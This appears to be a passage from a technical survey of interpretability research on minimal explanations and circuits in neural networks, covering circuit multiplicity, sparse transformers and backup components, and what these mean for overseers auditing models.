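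Additive models can't represent every rule. They can't compute XOR, for example, because the effect of one feature reverses depending on the value of the other. This limitation may matter little for some tables of data, on which additive models have achieved competitive accuracy, but a model that processes language has to account for how words affect each other's meaning.

### Networks trained to give short explanations

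Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, instead change how the network is trained. Their method works with most kinds of network. The trained network outputs a prediction, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

During training, the network processes a second version of each input, which keeps the features in the explanation and changes the others. The new values can be random, fixed, or chosen by an adversarial attack. The training penalizes wrong predictions, large explanations, and predictions for the second version that differ from those for the original.

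The table shows the results for images with adversarial changes.

| Task | Share of features in the explanation | Explanations that survived the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

The explanations are short, but there is no proof that they are sufficient. Nearly one in five of the explanations for photographs failed the attack, and a stronger attack might defeat some of the rest. There is also no guarantee that they are irreducible, let alone minimum. Their size depends partly on how heavily the training penalizes large sets. In an experiment on digits with this penalty near zero, the explanations stayed at about half the pixels, probably because the random starting values had put them there.

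The main advantage is speed, since the explanation comes with the prediction in a fraction of a millisecond. If the network is small enough for a verifier to handle, one check could then establish whether the explanation is sufficient. If it is, greedy deletion could start from that explanation instead of the whole image, which would take far fewer checks.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make circuits in language models smaller by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged computations from being spread over many neurons.

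To extract a circuit, they gave each small unit of the model, such as a neuron, an on-off switch, and trained the switches to keep the model's error on a task low with as few units on as possible. Switching a unit off fixed it at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, has 12 units and 9 connections.

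Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of similar capability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues report difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of frontier models.

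Sparsity does not guarantee a minimum circuit either. The paper calls its circuits minimal, but the search is a heuristic that sometimes leaves in unnecessary units. The researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The 16-fold difference is between the circuits the search found, so the smallest circuits may differ by less if the search works less well on dense models.

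Small circuits make stronger checks feasible. A circuit with 12 units has only 4,096 subsets, so one could test them all to establish whether the circuit is subset-minimal, even if the test isn't monotone. This wouldn't rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the model.

A small circuit may also misrepresent the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models and confirmed that sparse ones usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

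Another task was choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

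Drori concludes that the flaw is in the pruning method and not necessarily in sparse training. Unlike the original work, Drori set unused units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful.

### Whether the answer applies to the deployed model

The main objection to this approach is that its guarantees apply to a restricted model, while an overseer has to judge the model that a developer wants to release. The two models may reach the same predictions in different ways. A minimum explanation of an additive model doesn't help the overseer if the bank uses an ordinary neural network.

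The simplest reply is to deploy the restricted model. This is realistic for many decisions based on tables of data, such as lending, where an additive model may be accurate enough. It is unrealistic for frontier language models because of the drawbacks that Gao and colleagues report.

Another reply is that some guarantees carry over from a simplified model to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) simplifies a network by merging neurons that behave alike. For each class, the merged network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's score. If fixing some features keeps the predicted class's range above all the others, those features are also sufficient for the original network.

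An explanation that is irreducible for the merged network may be reducible for the original, because the merged network's score ranges may overlap when the original scores don't. In the paper's example, a network with three features predicts class 2. Fixing features 2 and 3 is enough to guarantee that prediction in the merged network, since class 1 then scores between 12 and 28 and class 2 between 31 and 59. Fixing only feature 3 widens the ranges to 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. But fixing feature 3 alone is enough for the original network, so feature 2 was unnecessary.

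The method therefore tests each failure on the original network. If the input that caused the failure also changes the original network's prediction, the feature stays in the explanation. If it doesn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, splitting off one neuron is enough to show that feature 3 suffices.

The process ends at the same irreducible set that greedy deletion would find if run in the same order on the original network. It took 36% to 56% less time on three image tasks, but the set it finds is no closer to the minimum.

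For language models, Gao and colleagues propose *bridges*, which translate between the internal activity of a dense model and that of a sparse model trained to match it. To test this, they changed the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model has an equally small circuit.

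The sparse models also led to a correct prediction about dense ones. Gao and colleagues found that a sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special models "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because the circuits are very clean. To limit this downside, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. It is unclear whether circuits for such behaviour would be small enough to understand. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting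 on leogao's 2025 announcement of the paper, pointed out that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than the handful of units that close a string.

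## The view that no single circuit should be sought, because many do the same job

Some researchers doubt that finding the smallest circuit is the right goal, even though better deletion orders, certified bounds and simpler models all bring researchers closer to it. If many different circuits pass the same faithfulness test, a proven minimum may still be only one of several valid explanations, and calling it "the" circuit for a behaviour would be misleading.

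### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit in it. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and it computed XOR. They ran each circuit with all the neurons and connections outside it deleted, and found 85 circuits that made no errors on the validation data.

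Even after a circuit is found, there can be many explanations of what its neurons compute. For each of the 85 circuits, the researchers listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of one very small network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers, with only ten neurons, contained 3,209 working circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Networks that do many jobs may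 therefore have fewer explanations per job, but an experiment with four logic gates is weak evidence about language models.

These counts include every circuit that works, even those with removable parts, so we can infer less from them about the smallest circuit than it might seem. The six-component XOR network in the first section has 16 passing circuits but only one smallest circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues doubt that size is a good enough reason to choose one circuit over another. They ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node, and report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

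### Ties for the smallest circuit

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the smallest circuit may not be unique. Components A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. If B is set to 0, A alone gives the right output for every input, and B does the same if A is set to 0. Both circuits have one component, so size can't be used to choose between them.

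The paper gets a unique answer by also requiring the circuit to respond as the full model does when someone sets a single component to a chosen value. Suppose X is 0 and someone sets A to 1. The full model then outputs 1, but the circuit {B} still outputs 0, because A is not part of it. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when someone changes B. Only {A, B} passes, so the unique answer is twice the size of {A} or {B}, the smallest circuits under the original test. Wang and colleagues had a similar aim when they chose a criterion that keeps both copies of a duplicated mechanism.

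Searching for a minimum circuit is still useful when several circuits tie for smallest. All minimum circuits have the same size by definition, so a lower bound on that size is equally informative whether one circuit reaches it or fifty do. But an overseer who finds one minimum circuit can't conclude from its size that the model relies on it rather than on another of the same size.

### Circuits with few edges in common

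Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for different ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), using a graph with about 32,500 edges. They looked for *sheaves*, which are circuits that must do the task on their own, with every edge outside them set to zero. Many other researchers instead fill those edges with values from another input, and those values can carry information that helps the circuit.

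The search gives each edge e a trainable score l_e, and a sigmoid function σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The higher this number, the more likely the search is to keep the edge. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the sum of several penalties: for wrong answers, for the number of edges kept, and for any ability the rest of the model still has without the circuit. Once the search has found a first circuit R, the researchers add a penalty for reusing its edges:

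overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × (sum of σ(l_e) over all edges e in R)

For the IOI task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 found in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this close to what chance would produce, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the model's components. They use 68% and 73% of the components and have most of those in common. On eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, the pairs of circuits shared 5% to 11% of their edges, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

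The search partly rules out circuits that don't overlap, because it favours circuits whose removal makes the model fail. If circuits A and B had no edges in common, removing A would leave B intact, so the rest of the model would still pass a monotone test. In the actual pair, removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the second circuit needs the 96 shared edges, or the test is not monotone and edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

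Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, with and without the overlap penalty. They also tried ACDC, Edge Pruning and EAP. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automated method, works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. It normally visits the attention heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary because the heads run in parallel. Chen and colleagues changed only this order. Edge Pruning trains a score for each edge, much as their own search does. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters and keeps a chosen number of the highest-scoring edges. EAP's circuits did the task relatively poorly, and changing only the names in the sentences changed the circuits. The table gives the IOI results for all the methods except EAP.

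| Method | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for sheaves, no overlap penalty | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| Search for sheaves, overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| ACDC, removed edges carry values from another input | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, removed edges set to zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
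| Edge Pruning, trained to choose the right name | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

ACDC deletes edges greedily, so we would expect the order to matter, as it did for the pixels that Ignatiev and colleagues deleted. But half the edges in an average ACDC circuit were missing from at least one of the others, even though the model, task and threshold were the same. A researcher who ran ACDC only once, in the default order, would not see this variation.

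The two Edge Pruning rows suggest that part of the variety comes from a loose test. A circuit that only has to prefer one name to another can get everything else about the output wrong. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, they shared far more edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this stability to the training objective, which keeps edges that have little to do with the task. But it could also arise because a stricter test rules out circuits that only happen to get the right answer.

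### Why many circuits might exist

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Suppose each edge adds its own fixed contribution to the model's output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same output. With enough circuits, some such pair will also share few edges. Small differences in output don't change the model's answers as long as the right answer scores far enough above the others.

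The experiments are much better evidence for this view than the theorem. The theorem's counting argument guarantees that two circuits match only when there are more circuits than possible test results. There are about 10^1,830 ways to choose 930 of 32,500 edges, but a test with 1,000 sentences, where the output for each can take 100 distinguishable values, has 10^2,000 possible results. Even when the argument holds, it shows only that two circuits agree with each other. The theorem assumes that they agree with the full model, and also that contributions simply add up, which is at best approximately true of a transformer.

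### The three-edge circuit

The edges in all 20 circuits might still be a core that every circuit needs. To test this, Chen and colleagues intersected the circuits they had found, which left 11 edges. Those 11 alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. The researchers then searched the core exhaustively for the most compact circuit that still worked, and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7%:

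input → MLP 0 → head 10.7 → output

MLP 0 is the first of the model's layers that process each word separately, and head 10.7 is an attention head near the end of the model.

With the overlap penalty, the search had returned circuits averaging 929 edges, about 310 times as many as the three-edge circuit. That is a huge gap if 86.7% accuracy is good enough, but the larger circuits were 99.6% accurate, and nobody knows how many edges a circuit needs to reach that level. Three has not been proven to be the minimum for 86.7% either, since the exhaustive search covered only the 11-edge core. Only a few hundred paths of one or two edges run from the input to the output, so checking whether any of them does as well would take little compute.

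The circuit may also work differently from the full model. It includes the edge that supplies the content head 10.7 copies, but not the edges that determine which words the head attends to, so the head probably gives all the earlier words equal weight. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the names they attend to. In an IOI sentence, the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once. A head that lowered the score of every name it read would lower the giver's more, leaving the recipient's name with the higher score. If this is right, the three-edge circuit gets its answers by counting names, using a head that normally lowers the correct answer's score in the full model. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

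Removing any one of the three edges from the full model, with all other edges left in place, kept accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two, or all three, reduced it to about 31%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the damaged model usually preferred the wrong name.

This result is strange for a chain, because cutting one link already stops anything from passing along it, so cutting a second should make little further difference. The edges have other effects, since MLP 0 feeds many later components and head 10.7 can influence the output through the last layer. But the paper does not explain why any single cut is harmless and any two are so damaging. Its main text describes the single removals as taking place within the three-edge circuit, where each would cut the only route from input to output, but the table of results shows that they took place in the full model.

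If the numbers are right, a method that scored each edge by removing only that edge from the full model would rate all three as unimportant, even though deleting all three would ruin the model's performance. Greedy deletion does better because it tests each removal after making the earlier ones. If it reached these edges first, it would delete whichever it tested first and keep the other two. Under a monotone test, the results would also mean that each pair of edges is a blocking set, so every passing circuit must contain at least two of the three. But nobody has shown that the test is monotone when removed edges are set to zero.

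### Whether anything is indispensable

When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They then split the task by word order. In half of the sentences, the recipient is the first person named ("Jason and Dustin found a necklace. Dustin gave it to"), and in the other half, the recipient is the second. Searching on each half separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three edges and kept less than 3.5% of the model. They conclude that the core looks essential only because researchers treat IOI as one task.

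*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to consider the two word orders separately. Standard methods average each edge's importance over all the examples and return one circuit, without checking whether the model processes them all the same way. If GPT-2 handled the two word orders differently, a single IOI circuit would blend two mechanisms.

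However, splitting the task also makes it easier. When the recipient always comes first, a circuit can succeed by repeating the first name, without determining who gives something to whom. Drori found a similar problem with pronouns, where pruning on a narrow set of sentences gave circuits that used a rule the full model did not use. The experiment therefore shows that each half of the task has circuits without the core, but not that the whole task does.

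### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

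The circuits looked specialized. Circuits for rarer words were larger in every model except the smallest, and two circuits for the same band shared slightly more edges than two for different bands. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges that appeared in any circuit were common to all five conditions.

The circuits nevertheless behaved similarly. The researchers took the edges common to all five conditions and added those found only for one kind of word, such as rare words. Depending on the model, this improved performance on the other kinds of words by 81% to 97% as much as on the kind the added edges came from. The researchers also copied the model's internal activity from a sentence with words in one frequency band into a sentence with words in another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output then followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, about as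 often as when both sentences came from the same band.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first word. In the six models that clearly used different components for the two rules, circuits for different rules shared about 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the method can tell two mechanisms apart, at least in small models that use clearly separate components for them.

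In the models above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. This suggests that the circuits are mostly variations on one route, or at least that ACDC usually finds the same one. If a model had three separate routes and each run found one of them at random, then about 37% of the time no route would appear in three of the five conditions. In those cases the shared edges would contain no complete route, so their average performance would be well below 99%. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave a similar result.

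### Where the two papers disagree

Chen and colleagues deny that circuits for a task converge on a common core, while Bayat Makou and colleagues find a core that accounts for almost all of the circuits' performance. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a core. When Bayat Makou and colleagues counted only edges common to all five conditions, those edges recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest Pythia model and only 14% in the largest. By this strict definition, Chen and colleagues found the more capable core, since their 11 edges were over 90% accurate. But their task is a choice between two names, so guessing gets half the answers right, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task requires the model to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary.

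The search methods also had different aims. Chen and colleagues penalized overlap in order to find the most dissimilar circuits they could. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the input data and ran ACDC as usual. Circuits with almost no edges in common may exist in the Pythia models too, but this experiment was unlikely to find them.

The treatment of removed edges probably matters as much. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly replaced them with values from a corrupted version of the prompt, while Chen and colleagues set them to zero. In the ACDC rows of the table, 29% of all the edges found were common to every circuit under the first treatment, but only 4% were under the second. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros, accuracy fell close to chance in the three largest models, so they could hardly have found a working core in those models.

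They are also more careful about what the variety of circuits means. It could come from an unstable search, from several circuits being equally valid descriptions of one computation, or from the model having several independent routes to the answer. They think their results support the first two explanations but do not establish the third. Chen and colleagues claim that the different mechanisms are active together in the normal model. Their own results make independent routes doubtful, since removing the first IOI circuit disabled the model even though over 90% of the second remained.

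The circuits may not always be equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers must make when looking for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The paper is about explanations that companies file with regulators. If the circuits behave differently, a company that files only one also chooses which behaviour the regulator sees.

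### Reporting a family of circuits

Researchers who hold this view recommend running the search several times and reporting which parts stay the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest at least three runs, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, keeping the edges that most runs select. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that circuits with different structures use different mechanisms. A report that followed this advice would list the shared and variable edges separately, along with how well the shared ones perform alone.

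Repeating the search takes a lot of compute. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten hours each, for models far smaller than those that most concern overseers. Doing only a few runs can also make the shared part look larger than it is. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the overlap penalty, the first two circuits shared 213 edges, the first five shared 41, and the first ten shared 25. The number reached 11 after sixteen runs and stayed there for the last four, but a different search might have reduced it further.

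Even an edge that appears in every run may not be necessary. The three edges of the small IOI circuit were shared by all the circuits the researchers intersected, yet removing any one of them from the full model leaves a circuit that is at least 99.8% accurate. Removing each edge from the full model in turn would reliably identify the indispensable ones only if the test were monotone.

The main objection to reporting families of circuits is that they are harder to read and check than single circuits. The 20 IOI circuits together contain 7,382 edges, almost a quarter of the model, and people already struggle to interpret one circuit with 900 edges. An overseer can check a single circuit by rerunning the faithfulness test, but a claim about what all the circuits for a behaviour have in common also covers circuits that nobody has found, so no number of successful runs can prove it.

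## What readers wrongly conclude from an irreducible finding

The four views disagree about whether the size gap leads to bad decisions. A list that is longer than necessary does no harm by itself, because the tool's guarantees about it still hold. It becomes dangerous when an overseer infers more from it than the tool guarantees and acts on that inference. The table lists seven conclusions that someone might draw from an irreducible sufficient set or circuit, and shows which would follow if the set or circuit were also a minimum.

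| Conclusion | Follows if irreducible? | Follows if minimum? | Decision that relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed parts are enough | Yes | Yes | Accepting the list as a valid reason for a prediction |
| The list fails if any part of it is dropped | Yes | Yes | Accepting that the list has no padding |
| The smallest answer is no larger than this one | Yes | Yes | Judging a behaviour simple enough to audit |
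| The model needs every listed part | No | No | Disabling one listed part to stop a behaviour |
| The model does not use the parts left out | No | No | Placing a monitor on the listed parts only |
| Removing all the listed parts removes the behaviour | No | No | Deleting a dangerous capability |
| The behaviour is at least this complex | No | Yes, if complexity means number of parts | Judging a model too complex to audit |

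The OR model from the first section shows that the last four conclusions can all be false at once. With ten features, all equal to 1, greedy deletion can return the nine features x2 to x10. None of them is necessary, because x1 alone is enough to make the output 1. The model also uses x1, which is not on the list. Setting all nine listed features to 0 leaves the output at 1. The smallest explanation has only one feature.

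If the tool instead returns x1, the minimum, the overseer no longer overestimates the complexity, but the other three conclusions are still false. The model doesn't need x1, it uses features not on the list, and setting x1 to 0 changes nothing.

Proving that an answer is the smallest therefore corrects only one of the four mistakes. The other three arise because a model can have several answers, and a minimum is only one of them. This helps explain why people with different views can seem to be discussing different problems. Those who accept irreducible answers and those who want certified bounds disagree about how badly an answer can overstate complexity, while those who would report a family of circuits are mostly worried about the other three mistakes.

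The complexity mistake matters only if the gap is large. Ignatiev and colleagues usually found gaps of about one feature or less, which would hardly change an overseer's decision. But Bassan and colleagues found a fourfold gap on breast-cancer data, which could change it.

To delete a behaviour, an overseer has to remove a blocking set, not just one circuit. In the OR model, each corresponding contrastive set contains only x1 and any one of the other features. Setting those two features to 0 changes the output, although setting all nine listed features to 0 does not. A monitor that must notice every occurrence of a behaviour also has to watch at least one part of every route to it, and an explanation of one route doesn't show where the others are.

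### The "Lion King" neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in language models have one main job that people can understand. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examines a demonstration from the essay. The model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was only 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%.

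The demonstration shows that the group matters, but a reader could easily conclude that the answer depends on exactly these 18 neurons. Yavuz notes that the public write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the group's size or what smaller subsets of those neurons do. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so Yavuz tested similar groups in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

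The test used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step leads to Simba and the second to Scar. For each question that a model could answer reliably, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to strongly influence the answer. Yavuz then gave the model the two-step question, but replaced some of these neurons' values with the values they take when the question is only who the main character is. The answer "flips" if the model now scores Simba above Scar. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

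| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Median smallest flipping subset, all flipped questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

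The full group of 12 neurons was never irreducible. For 8 of the 28 flipped questions, a single neuron was enough. Reporting all 12 would typically overstate the number required by a factor of three in Qwen and six in the other two models.

Shrinking the group still leaves a problem, because in 17 of the 28 cases there were two irreducible subsets with no neurons in common. An early version of the analysis tested irreducibility by removing one neuron at a time. This shows only local minimality, so Yavuz replaced that test with a check that no proper subset flips the answer.

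These subsets change an answer, so they resemble contrastive sets more than sufficient ones. This affects what an overlap of zero means. Two separate sufficient sets are alternatives, and the model can lose one and still give the same answer. Two separate contrastive sets are two weak points, and disturbing either is enough to change the answer. An overseer who knew about only one of them might wrongly assume that it was safe to modify the rest of the model. (Yavuz's method also pushes the model towards "Simba" by copying in values from a question with that answer, so it doesn't purely test what the original answer relied on.)

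The minimum sizes hold only within the 12 selected neurons. A smaller or quite different group might exist elsewhere in the model, and the selection method could miss neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the model's scores, without checking the text it would generate. Yavuz did check the generated text for four of Qwen's four-neuron subsets for the *Lion King* question. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

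Non-overlapping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. This makes sense because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so there are more ways to overcome a small lead. But Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen, and the questions differ in other ways, so the finding is exploratory.

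### A group that passes the usual checks

In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 also reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions. A reader might naturally conclude that these neurons carry the model's knowledge of capitals.

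Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, and the lead changed by about 1% or less. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, perhaps to handle the format of the questions, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about any particular capital. A monitor on these neurons would be useless for detecting which city the model would name.

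Wang and colleagues avoided setting components to zero because later parts of a model may depend on a component's average output. The comparison with random neurons can't reveal this problem, so Yavuz recommends also replacing the neurons' values with those from similar inputs, and reporting the size of the effective subsets and the model's initial confidence.

On the two-step questions, the selected neurons seemed specific to their own question. Replacing the same neurons' values in a different question, with values from that question's first step, had only a small effect. But copying in values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the right answer's lead about half as much as copying in the matching values. So part of the switch from Scar to Simba probably comes from general disruption rather than information about Simba.

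### Backup components

Researchers have known since the first detailed study of the IOI circuit that removing a circuit doesn't always remove the behaviour it produces. Wang and colleagues found three Name Mover Heads that copy the right name to the output. They expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three at once, but its score fell by only 5% because eight other heads, which they called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over.

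This led them to propose a test of *completeness*. Remove the same group of components K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare their scores:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In a complete circuit, this difference is small for every group K within the circuit. A circuit that contains only one of two duplicate mechanisms fails the test, because when K is that copy, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit while the full model still works.

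For the 26-head circuit, a search for the most damaging groups of heads to delete found differences of up to 3.09 between the circuit's score and the model's, or 87% of the model's original score. So even a circuit that deliberately includes the backups can badly mispredict what the model will do after a deletion.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some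 late layers that normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less.

In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Someone who measured a layer's importance only by removing it would therefore see less than a third of its direct contribution. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its removal.

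### Finding the backups

Backups are hard to find because they may do very little until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model, because removing either changes nothing. Greedy deletion could therefore discard every backup before it reaches the main components, and return an irreducible circuit that contains no sign of them.

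Their solution is to remove the main components first and measure how much more each remaining component then matters:

growth of u = (effect of removing u after the main components are gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

A backup has a large growth score, while a component that is irrelevant or equally important in both cases scores about zero. On the IOI task, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups.

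Gong and colleagues also measured how the backups take over. Removing the three Name Mover Heads reduced the right name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. An overseer who relied on those effects would underestimate how much the model depends on these heads as a group.

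The method needs only two runs of the model per candidate on each input, plus two shared runs, but researchers must already know the main components. Its results are also weaker beyond the IOI circuit. In tests on several kinds of component, the growth score correlated positively with each head's share of the repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected always completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they beat a stronger alternative, the next heads of the same type, in only five.

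### Components that were active all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "backup" components already counteract the main ones in the intact model, although the name suggests that they switch on when a main one fails. On this account, removing a main component also removes what the backups were opposing, so the output changes less than expected.

They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the neurons' signal with a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it doesn't favour either verdict, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. If a compensating component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, it approximately followed a straight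 line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes independently of the main neurons, and γ is the strength of its connection to them. If γ is negative, the component helps less as the main signal gets stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a *counterweight*. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well.

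The evidence covers one kind of question, and the researchers chose components that visibly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may be quite different among other components. But the researchers also tested the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This account fits some of Gong and colleagues' results. The eight backups contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, so as a group they were not completely dormant, and their contribution grew gradually as more main heads were removed. The disagreement matters in practice because an overseer could find a counterweight by studying the intact model, while a truly dormant backup appears only after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues found that the model's weights alone indicate reasonably well which components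 have the strongest connections. Either way, readers would be wrong to treat the parts outside an irreducible circuit as unused.

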